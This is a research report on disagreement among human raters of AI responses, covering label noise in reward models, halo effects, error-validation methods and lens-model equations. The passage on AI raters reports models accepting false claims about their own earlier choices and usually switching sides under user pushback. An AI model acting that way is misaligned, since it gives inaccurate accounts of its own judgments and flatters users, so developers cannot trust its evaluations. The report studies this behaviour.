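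Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset after reversing 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Both were tested on pairs with the original labels. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with 33% for the larger model.

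The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. If 80% of raters prefer A, the two scores differ by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 20% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. A still scores higher, as it would with any share of reversals below one half. Accuracy therefore hardly drops, and a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the problem.

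Errors in close pairs did more damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. The corrupted models also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Both models are very small by current standards, and Wu notes that larger ones may tolerate more errors.

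### Halo effects in criterion scores

Raters can misreport why they made a choice, and the halo effect can also distort their answers when a researcher asks only what they perceived. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) demonstrated this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* with models that are now long out of date, but there is little reason to think that raters have changed.

One study asked people to check AI responses for a list of errors, including irrelevance, repetition, factual mistakes and self-contradiction. To test their attention, it sometimes included a response that the model had written for a different request. For example, a good description of a garden hose is irrelevant to a question about storing rice, but that doesn't make it less factual. The instructions explicitly told people to count correct but unrelated information against relevance, but not against factuality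 or contradiction.

The raters correctly marked these responses down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decided that a response was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

Some raters may instead have misread the question. "Does the response contradict itself?" is easy to confuse with "Does it contradict the request?", and a fluent description of the wrong product might well seem factually wrong as an answer. In either case, taking the scores literally would mislead a researcher.

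However, raters did not mark the misplaced responses down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easy to see. Factual accuracy takes work to check, and raters agreed with each other least about it. So if Tom gives Response A a low score for formatting, he is probably describing its formatting, but a low score for accuracy may only reflect his dislike of the response. It doesn't show that he and Mara perceive the response's accuracy differently.

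Raters can also misperceive a response without disliking it in general. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write in a cautious or assertive tone, then compared the factual errors raters found with those the researchers found in a smaller sample.

| Tone of the response | Responses in which raters found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
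|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so their percentages are rough, and they knew what they were looking for. Even so, the raters reported less than a third as many errors in assertive responses as in cautious ones, and the researchers' figures contain no evidence that assertive responses were more accurate. A rater who says "I chose it because it was accurate" may sincerely have found it accurate without knowing that its confident tone created that impression.

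Asking about criteria might even change the overall judgment. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked for errors and from a separate group who had never seen the list of errors. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error, which the researchers attribute to priming. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the first group also reported the errors, and people's overall scores naturally agree better with errors they noticed themselves. A fair test would compare both sets of scores with errors found by a third group.

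### Why this response, or why this one over that one?

The form of the question also affects which reasons people give. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of raters score single responses from 1 to 7 and another group choose between the same responses in pairs. For about 60% of 500 pairs, the preference implied by the scores differed from the raters' direct choice.

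That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between raters. Even when raters all used the paired format, a single rater agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when one side called a tie. Isolating the effect of the format would require having the same people use both formats, or having two separate groups use the same one.

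The written explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected for 50 prompts are more informative about raters' reasons. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules. Neither response obeyed the rules. Two of the three raters who compared the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them explained that the longer response had turned the task into a riddle, while the shorter one was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters who saw one response at a time hardly mentioned such things. They checked each response against the rules, found that the longer one broke more of them, and rated it about 2 out of 7 and the shorter one about 4.

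In another example, both responses were good. People who scored them separately mostly explained that each had followed the instructions, while those who compared them looked for small differences, such as whether a question asked about the past or the future. Bansal and colleagues selected these examples and did not count how often the pattern occurred, but the pattern makes sense. A rater who sees one response compares it with the instructions or with an idea of a good answer, while a rater who sees two has to find a difference between them, so a flaw they share doesn't help the rater choose, however serious it is.

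To explain a disagreement, it is better to ask raters why they preferred one response than why they gave each score. If Mara and Tom each explain their score for Response A, both may say that it is correct and well organised, which does not explain why they chose differently. If the form instead asks what made one response better than the other, Tom has to name a difference between A and B. His answer may still be a justification he thought of afterwards, but it could at least explain his choice.

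### Can AI raters explain themselves?

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can report what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights. The models' reports of their own weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from new choices, and at about 0.75 after extra training on examples of correct reports. For versions that had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The options were also lists of numbers, so a model might do much worse at reporting how length or tone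 affects its judgment of a text. Wu tested judgments of texts by calmly telling 15 AI models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. However, the models could reread their earlier explanations. When the first answer had contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still corrected nearly every one. When a user said that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, most models gave in, and the typical model switched sides 91% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both experiments, so a developer who wants to rely on an AI rater's reasons would need to repeat the tests.

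## Can reasons separate mistakes from real differences of view?

A stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't identify what caused a choice. If Tom writes that Response A never tells the user to throw the rice away when it does, he has made a mistake, but if he writes that a worried user wants a short answer, there is nothing to correct. Researchers have tried to sort disagreements this way, either by working out the causes themselves or by asking raters to review their own reasons.

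### Causes that researchers assigned

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept every rater's judgments. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In the unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

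The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes, from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Class | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
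|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it can't do | 4% | 4% |
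| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes. With samples this small, any of the larger shares could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, length is the most common cause in both datasets. In one contested pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

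Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, not rater error. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they assigned the causes by reading the responses and did not ask the raters. Reading the responses can show that one answer is seven times as long as the other, but not that the difference in length caused the disagreement. Answers also differ in length in pairs where all the raters agree. Since the researchers examined only contested pairs, we can't tell which differences cause disagreement and which are simply common.

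The list also has no class for a rater's slip. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in a response, which some raters may overlook or consider minor. After a slip like Tom's, a researcher would see a long answer, a short answer and a split vote, and would probably attribute the disagreement to length.

Ordinary reward models do not help find contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the models give such pairs a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. When a strongly contested pair is compared with one that raters agreed on, random guessing would give the contested pair the smaller gap half the time. The reward models did so between 40% and 49% of the time. Models trained on every vote did no better than those trained on majority labels, which omit the split, even though the Bradley–Terry formula can represent a split as a small gap. An AI model acting as a judge also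 failed to separate the two kinds of pair, naming a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the pairs where raters clearly agreed.

The researchers improved on this by training reward models to predict a spread of possible scores for each response. These models ranked the two kinds of pair correctly 58% to 65% of the time. A developer could use them to flag pairs that people are likely to disagree on, but would still need to find out why they disagree.

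Some disagreement may come from how the developer asked the question. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people both score single responses and choose between them. They had 33 students judge 720 pairs, with two students for each pair. Only about a quarter of the items on which the two students disagreed most in one format were also among the most contested in the other, compared with roughly 10% to 15% expected by chance. Nobody repeated the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. But if most of these disagreements had come from settled differences of view, we would expect more of them to appear in both formats.

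### Judging one's own reasons a month later

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, let the raters themselves decide what had been a mistake. The task was natural language inference. A rater reads a premise and a statement, and decides whether the premise makes the statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The procedure, known as VariErr, has four steps:

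1. Four raters label 500 items, all from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed. They may give an item more than one label, and they write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four raters see all the explanations for each item, without names and including their own. They judge whether each explanation makes sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
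3. The researchers call an explanation self-validated if its author says yes, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three raters do.
4. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations is self-validated.

The premise of one item says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, a kind of advertising insert. The statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5.

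| Label | Explanation | Did the author accept it later? | Other raters who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | No | 0 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise gives only the lowest price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise gives no maximum price | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5" | No | 2 of 3 |

The procedure treats the entailment and contradiction labels as errors and keeps the neutral label. The entailment label looks like a mistake, since its explanation contains barely any argument. The contradiction label is less clearly a mistake. The rater who chose it gave it up, but two of the other three raters found its explanation reasonable.

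Across all 500 items, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only self-validated explanations, and to 0.69 when they kept only peer-validated ones. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 and then to 1.28. So some disagreement disappeared when raters reconsidered, but some remained even after their peers had judged the reasons.

The figure of 0.69 is partly a product of the method. Peer validation removes a label when most of the other raters reject the argument for it, and removing unpopular views would raise agreement even if they were all sound. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of mistakes, because only the rater who wrote an explanation could withdraw it.

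Some of the remaining disagreement seems to depend on the individual rater. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four raters used the three labels at different rates. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both stable individual tendencies and momentary lapses in the same data.

### Did the raters correct a mistake or follow the others?

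A rater can reject their own earlier explanation without having made a mistake. Raters were asked whether the explanation made sense, so they might reject a badly written one while still believing the label is right. A rater with no settled view might also choose differently the second time. The procedure also treats "I don't know" as a failure to validate, so a label with only one explanation is counted as an error if the rater who wrote it is unsure.

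Conversely, some mistakes will survive. A rater who misunderstood the definition of "neutral" in August will probably still misunderstand it in December. Of the 153 neutral explanations that failed at least one of the two kinds of validation, 92 failed only peer validation. Either the raters who wrote them were repeating a mistake or their peers were rejecting a legitimate reading, and the procedure can't distinguish between the two.

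Conformity is harder to rule out. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names and had the raters work in different weeks, which should have reduced social pressure. Anonymity may also have made it easier for people to criticise their own work. But each rater could still see that three explanations supported one label and only one supported another. The rater who chose contradiction might have realised that "as low as" doesn't set a maximum, or might have noticed that two people had chosen neutral. To separate these two causes, researchers could show raters their own explanations first and the others' afterwards. They could also show one argument for each label, so that nobody could count votes.

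Raters were more likely to withdraw labels that had little support from their peers, but they still kept many of them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 combinations of item and label by how many times peers had accepted an explanation for them. Raters had withdrawn 47 of the 100 labels with the least support and stood by the other 53. We would expect them to have withdrawn about 15 in a random 100.

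An earlier project had collected 100 crowdworkers' labels for each of these items. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the raters' labels by how few crowdworkers had chosen them, the 100 rarest included only 35 errors. A developer who deleted those 100 labels as noise would also have removed 65 that the raters still stood by.

### Explanations written by AI models

VariErr is slow, taking each rater about 26 hours for the labels and explanations and another 15 for the judgments. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used AI models for both steps. Two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, all now outdated, wrote as many distinct explanations as they could for each possible label, then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

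The models had the option of not explaining a label that made no sense, but they rarely used it. Three of the four generated explanations for all three labels on every item, while the human raters together used an average of 1.76 labels per item. Because a fluent writer can defend almost any label, a reason is weak evidence that a judgment is sound unless it holds up when someone checks it.

All four models also gave their explanations lower scores when they saw all their explanations for an item together than when they judged them one at a time. The larger Llama model's average fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Since the models were under no social pressure, this drop suggests that seeing alternatives can be enough to make a reason look weaker. The same could have happened to the VariErr raters, although people and language models may react differently.

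The errors EVADE found poorly matched those found by human raters. In its best configuration, human raters had withdrawn 31 of the 100 labels it rated as most doubtful. Zuo and colleagues then tested both sets of corrections by training small language models to predict how crowdworkers would label other items. Removing the errors found by human raters made these predictions worse, while removing those found by AI models made the predicted labels more accurate but usually made the predicted percentages slightly less accurate.

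Models score well on the test by matching the labels of 100 crowdworkers, who also make mistakes, so training data without mistakes could make a model worse at predicting those labels. Alternatively, the VariErr raters may have withdrawn some reasonable labels, so we can't conclude that the AI models were better at recognising errors. To decide between these explanations, we would need test items that someone had already checked for errors.

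### When there is no correct answer

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their method to work for other tasks, but they tested it only on language inference. The definitions of entailment, neutral and contradiction give raters a shared standard for rejecting a bad argument, which preferences lack. If Tom explains that he chose B because it was shorter, Mara can agree that his reason makes sense and still prefer A. Nearly every honest explanation would pass the test, and those that failed might only express an unusual taste.

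A version of VariErr for preferences would need to separate three questions that the original combines. The first is whether the rater's claims about the responses are true. Anyone can check Tom's claim that A never tells the user to throw the rice away, and it is false. The second is whether the rater still prefers the same response after learning that a claim was false. Tom might withdraw his reason but keep his choice, because he also finds A too long. The third is whether other people regard the reason as legitimate, even if they do not share it. Mara's opinion of Tom's taste for short answers should not decide whether his vote counts.

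The researcher would also need a comparison group. Suppose 100 raters who chose B see the pair again a month later, and 15 of them switch to A without reading anyone's reasons. In a similar group of 100 that does read the reasons, 25 switch. Only about 10 of those 25 switches are due to the reasons, and the other 15 to inconsistency. Even some of the 10 may not be corrections. When a rater of language inference changes a label after hearing a good argument, the first label was probably wrong. But if Mara persuades Tom that a nervous user would want an explanation, his view has changed, and his original choice may have accurately recorded the old one.

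Even if Tom accepted his own explanation, that also wouldn't prove that it had caused his choice. In Wu's experiment, some raters defended a response they had rejected, and they might well have approved of that defence a month later. Reasons are therefore more useful for exposing a false belief about a response than for confirming a rater's account of why they preferred it.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

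Sometimes the reasons suggest that no rater made a mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to fictional messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm. Depending on the factor, only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from noise. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

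The psychiatrists agreed least on how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Careless slips could not produce a pattern that regular, but the scores alone don't explain it. In an interview after the ratings, C said a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

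C's account is a good example of what reasons can add, because anyone can test it. Jafari and colleagues have released the data, so another researcher could check whether the 28 responses that C did not rate 2 contain such reminders more often than the rest.

Jafari and colleagues also describe three broader clinical philosophies. A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. The evidence for these is weaker. The researchers searched the interviews for explanations of patterns they had already found in the scores, and such explanations are easy to fit afterwards. They say that A gave the highest scores because a response only had to avoid harm, but if A had been the strictest, a concern for safety would have explained that too. They also describe the harm scales inconsistently,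 saying that 5 was the best score on every factor but then taking C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger.

In a better test, experts would state their approach before rating anything, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for future work, and researchers would then use it to predict their scores. The test should also include repeat ratings. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

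Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would help. They argue that the psychiatrists would have had to abandon a defensible position, and that any agreement might show only that the group had settled on a shared view. But a clearer form could remove part of the problem in the dispute about limits. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI, but they disagree about whether it has to. A single score combines the two questions, so a difference in values looks like a difference in what they perceived.

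### When both responses are acceptable

Raters can also appear to disagree because the form makes them choose. If Mara and Tom would be happy with either answer about rice, their opposite choices show a small difference at most. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by removing the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian raters read AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three raters marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained each decision.

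In 70% of cases, a rater accepted more than one response to the same prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. If a developer had kept only the most popular response, the others would have looked as if raters had rejected them. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the user's career.

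The 79% doesn't show that raters agreed about which responses deserved approval, because raters who accepted responses at random could have produced about the same figure. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of its three raters, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The raters' written explanations are better evidence that they considered their approvals, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

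The finding about individual raters doesn't have this problem. Raters often found several responses acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues warn that forcing a choice can create the single winner that a reward model then learns to favour.

However, a rater who accepts both responses may still prefer one. Mara might consider B perfectly safe and still strongly prefer A. A form with separate questions about which responses are acceptable, which one is better and by how much could distinguish raters who accept both but prefer one from those who have no preference.

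## How much disagreement comes from perception, weights or inconsistency?

A comment or an interview can explain one disagreement, but a developer with thousands of split votes needs to know which causes are common. When two raters have scored the same responses, a researcher can estimate how similar their criteria are and how consistently each rater applies them. If the raters also scored each response on individual criteria, the researcher can separate what they perceived from how they weighted it. The calculations are simple, but they rest on assumptions that often don't hold for real ratings.

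### The lens equation for two raters

In 1965 Hammond adapted the lens model to disagreements by putting a second person where the hidden quantity had been. Suppose Mara and Tom score the same large set of responses, and a researcher fits a separate linear regression to each person's scores, using the same cues. Each score is then the sum of the equation's prediction, Ŷ, and a residual, e, which is the part the equation misses. With M for Mara and T for Tom:

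Y_M = Ŷ_M + e_M and Y_T = Ŷ_T + e_T

Linear regression always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the cues. Tom's predictions are a weighted sum of those same cues, so Mara's residuals are uncorrelated with his predictions too, and his residuals with hers. The covariance of their scores, which measures how far the scores rise and fall together, therefore has only two parts:

cov(Y_M, Y_T) = cov(Ŷ_M, Ŷ_T) + cov(e_M, e_T)

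To turn this into a correlation, the researcher divides by the standard deviations of both sets of scores. If R_M is the correlation between Mara's scores and her equation's predictions, the standard deviation of the predictions is R_M times that of her scores, and the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − R_M²) times that of her scores. The result is

r = G R_M R_T + C √(1 − R_M²) √(1 − R_T²)

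- r is the correlation between Mara's and Tom's scores, or how much they agree.
- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions. It measures how similar the raters' policies are, meaning the weights they apply.
- R_M and R_T measure how closely each rater's scores follow that rater's own equation.
- C is the correlation between the residuals, or how much the raters agree for reasons that the equations miss.

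Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, drop the last term because it is usually small. Agreement is then just G × R_M × R_T, and very different pairs of raters can reach the same figure:

| The two raters | G | R for each | Agreement | Agreement if each rater averages four judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, applied loosely | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
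| Different policies, applied steadily | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

If the differences between scores are roughly normally distributed, the two raters in either pair would choose the same response about 72% of the time, so the pairs would look alike from their votes alone. The last column shows that, if everything the equations miss is chance, collecting more judgments from the same people would resolve most of the first pair's disagreement but very little of the second's.

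Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, call the first kind of case false disagreement, because the raters agree in principle but not in practice. Conversely, two people with different policies can give the same answer by chance.

Most pairs of raters have different policies and also judge inconsistently. The effects of these two causes multiply, so the contribution of each depends on the other and can't be given as a single figure. For example, if G is 0.7 and R is 0.8 for both raters, agreement is 0.45. Giving the raters identical policies would raise it by 0.19, to 0.64. If they were already perfectly consistent, the same change would raise it by 0.30, from 0.70 to 1.

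G also depends on which responses the raters see. Suppose Mara puts 70% of the weight on thoroughness and 30% on ease of use, and Tom does the reverse. If the two attributes vary equally and independently, G is 0.72. If thorough responses tend to be easier to use, with a correlation of 0.5, G rises to 0.90. If they tend to be harder to use, with a correlation of −0.5, G falls to 0.35. A developer could therefore change how much the same two raters appear to agree just by changing the mix of responses.

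An R of 0.8 matches the average that Karelaia and Hogarth found. Doherty and Roose found lower values in 1976, when 16 insurance agency managers judged job candidates from 66 cues. On cases not used to fit the equations, the managers' values of R ran from 0.45 to 0.70. At 0.70, the judgments of two managers with identical policies would correlate at only 0.49. But the researchers estimated the 66 weights from just 200 cases, so some of the apparent inconsistency probably came from poorly estimated equations.

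### When the equation misses something stable

Doherty and colleagues use the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², to estimate inconsistency, which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call "occasion noise" in their book *Noise*. But R can also be low because Mara uses a cue nobody measured, or a rule that no weighted sum can describe.

Repeated judgments can separate chance from these stable habits. Suppose Mara's R is 0.8, so her equation explains 64% of the variation in her scores and leaves 36% unexplained. A few weeks later, she scores the same responses again. If her two sets of scores correlate at 0.64, the whole 36% is inconsistency. If they correlate at 0.90, only 10% is inconsistency, and the other 26% is a stable part of her judgment that the equation leaves out.

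The stable part can change what the researcher should conclude about Mara and Tom. Suppose Tom's figures are the same as Mara's and G is 1, so their policies look identical, and the missing cue is a friendly tone. If both like it equally, C is positive and their agreement is 0.90, but if Tom dislikes it as much as Mara likes it, C is negative and their agreement falls to 0.38. A researcher who ignored C and had no repeated judgments would wrongly blame the low agreement on carelessness instead of their opposite tastes.

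Repeats can't show whether the stable part comes from a missing cue or a non-linear rule. To find out, the researcher could give Mara pairs of responses that match on every measured cue. Any rule based only on those cues, however complicated, would score both responses the same. If she keeps preferring one of them, she must be using something else. If she doesn't, a more flexible equation, such as the monotone one described earlier, may account for the stable part.

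Raters don't have to repeat every item. In a 1978 study of academic salaries, Roose and Doherty had 42 faculty members assign salaries to 175 profiles and repeated 25 of them to check reliability. Choosing how long to wait before the repeat is harder. After an hour, Mara may remember her first score and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. After a year, she may have changed her mind for good reasons, and the calculation would count that change as noise.

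Having too few judgments causes a different error. Suppose Mara and Tom share one policy, each with an R of 0.8, and the researcher fits ten cues to 50 judgments from each of them. The regression also fits some of the chance variation in their judgments, which differs between the two raters. The estimates would be around 0.90 for G and 0.84 for R, or about 0.82 and 0.89 with 25 judgments each. Inconsistency would then look like a difference in policy, which is a serious problem for datasets in which each person judges only a few dozen responses.

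*Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* reports that fitting a separate regression for each person can also badly bias G if the regression omits a cue or an interaction, or assumes the wrong shape for a relationship. In simulations, a hierarchical model of the kind Cash and Oppenheimer used was markedly more accurate. The simulations compared people with true outcomes, but G is calculated the same way for two raters, so comparisons between raters are probably open to the same bias. However, a hierarchical model pulls unusual raters towards the group, so it may hide some of the differences that fitting each person separately exaggerates.

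### Why people who wanted to agree could not

Hammond, and later Berndt Brehmer, used the two-person equation to study disagreements in which nobody had anything to gain. In the standard experiment, as Dhami and Olsson describe it, researchers separately train two people to rely on different cues when solving a problem. They then ask the pair to cooperate on new problems that match neither person's training, without telling them that their training differed.

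For each problem, each person studies the cues, makes a judgment and tells the other what it is. If they disagree, they discuss the problem until they reach a joint answer. Each person then privately records a revised judgment, which shows whether they were persuaded or merely gave way. If the problem has a correct answer, the researchers reveal it at the end.

Brehmer found that the pairs' policies became more similar, but their disagreement hardly fell because both people also became less consistent. People gave up their old policies faster than they learned to apply new ones. If G rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while each person's R falls from 0.90 to 0.67, for example, the equation gives agreement of about 0.40 both before and after, although the main cause of disagreement has changed from different policies to inconsistency.

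Something similar could happen when a developer gives raters new guidelines. If the raters drop their old habits before they master the new rules, their agreement may not improve for a while. A developer who looked only at agreement might conclude that the guidelines had failed, or that the raters had incompatible values, when the raters needed more practice.

Other experiments changed the problems. When the cues predicted the correct answer poorly, pairs agreed less, again because people were less consistent and not because their policies were further apart. When the cues were correlated with each other, pairs agreed more even though they had moved less towards a common policy. As the example of thoroughness and ease of use suggests, two people can rely on different cues and still mostly agree if the cues usually point the same way.

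People are bad at recognising when inconsistency causes a disagreement. In a 1976 review quoted by Doherty and colleagues, Brehmer argued that someone who can find no pattern in an opponent's judgments will look for another explanation, often "hidden sinister motives". Balke, Hammond and Meyer re-enacted the negotiations over a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. They had three of the original negotiators from each side rate 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues, including pay and the contract's duration. The negotiators' ratings did not closely match the weights they reported for themselves. After years of bargaining, they were also confident that they knew their counterparts' policies, but they understood them poorly.

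Brehmer's main result may not apply to every kind of disagreement. McCarthy (1977), in *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, argued that the usual experiment works against agreement because researchers keep revealing the correct answer, so people adapt to the problem and not to each other. McCarthy instead recruited people who already held opposing beliefs, let them talk freely, gave them no correct answers and made joint judgments optional. Conflict fell considerably, and most of the agreement remained when people later made judgments in private. Participants also predicted that their partners' judgments would be closer to their own than they were.

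Rating AI responses is closer to McCarthy's set-up, since raters bring their own beliefs and usually don't learn whether they were right. Discussion is therefore more likely to bring them together. However, McCarthy changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. All the participants also had policies that a weighted sum could describe.

Whether raters should converge is a separate question. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which fines trucking companies, found that its investigators were setting different fines for identical violations. From 2005, a team that included a co-author of the *Noise* commentary had investigators judge sample cases independently, then showed them differences they had not known about in how they weighted criteria such as culpability and past conduct. After several rounds of discussion and field tests, the investigators agreed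 on a formula, which the agency put on every investigator's laptop.

A regulator has an obvious reason to want the same answer for identical violations, but a developer has less reason to want the same answer from Mara and Tom. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would count the steady difference between the two as a form of noise, while Doherty and colleagues object that such differences often reflect honest disagreement. We can use the equation to show that the difference is steady, but not to decide whether to remove it.

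### Separating perception from weights

When the researcher builds the equations from cues, G can be low because raters differ in perception or weights. With criterion scores, the researcher can in principle calculate how much each contributes.

Take a single attribute. Mara's score for it, x_M, adds w_M x_M to her overall judgment, where w_M is her weight, and Tom's adds w_T x_T to his. The difference between these contributions is exactly

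w_M x_M − w_T x_T = (mean weight)(x_M − x_T) + (mean score)(w_M − w_T)

Suppose Mara scores Response A 8 out of 10 for thoroughness and her weight on thoroughness is 0.7, while Tom's score is 6 and his weight is 0.3. Multiplying score by weight gives contributions of 5.6 and 1.8, a difference of 3.8. Perception accounts for 1.0 of that difference, which is the 2-point gap in scores times the mean weight of 0.5. Weights account for the other 2.8, which is the 0.4 gap in weights times the mean score of 7.

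Using the means is a compromise that treats both raters alike. Perception would account for 1.4 if the researcher used Mara's weight to value the difference in scores, and 0.6 with Tom's weight.

A bigger problem is that the split depends on which point on the scale counts as zero. If the researcher measured the same scores from the middle of the scale, 8 and 6 would become 3 and 1. Perception would still account for 1.0, but weights would account for only 0.8, so the share due to weights would drop from 74% to 44% even though the raters hadn't changed.

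Comparing two responses removes this problem because the starting point cancels out. The researcher replaces each score with the difference between a rater's scores for A and B, applies the formula to each attribute, and adds up the results. The table shows the results for the two versions of Mara and Tom's disagreement from the start of this report, and for a third that combines their weights from the first version with their scores from the second.

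| What differs between the raters | Mara's margin for A | Tom's margin for A | Gap | Due to perception | Due to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | +1.2 | −1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Criterion scores only | +0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both | +1.5 | −2.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Mara chooses A and Tom chooses B in every row, but the formula gives three different explanations.

With real raters, the researcher would estimate the weights by regressing each rater's overall judgments on their own criterion scores. The equations would not fit perfectly, so the gap would also have a third part, the difference between the two raters' residuals. Over many pairs of responses, the researcher can divide each part's covariance with the gap by the gap's variance to get shares that add up to 100%. A share can be negative if, for example, Tom's perceptions tend to bring his judgment closer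 to Mara's while his weights move it further away.

Raters still need to repeat their judgments, including their criterion scores. If Tom would score A differently for thoroughness tomorrow, part of what the formula counts as perception is inconsistency.

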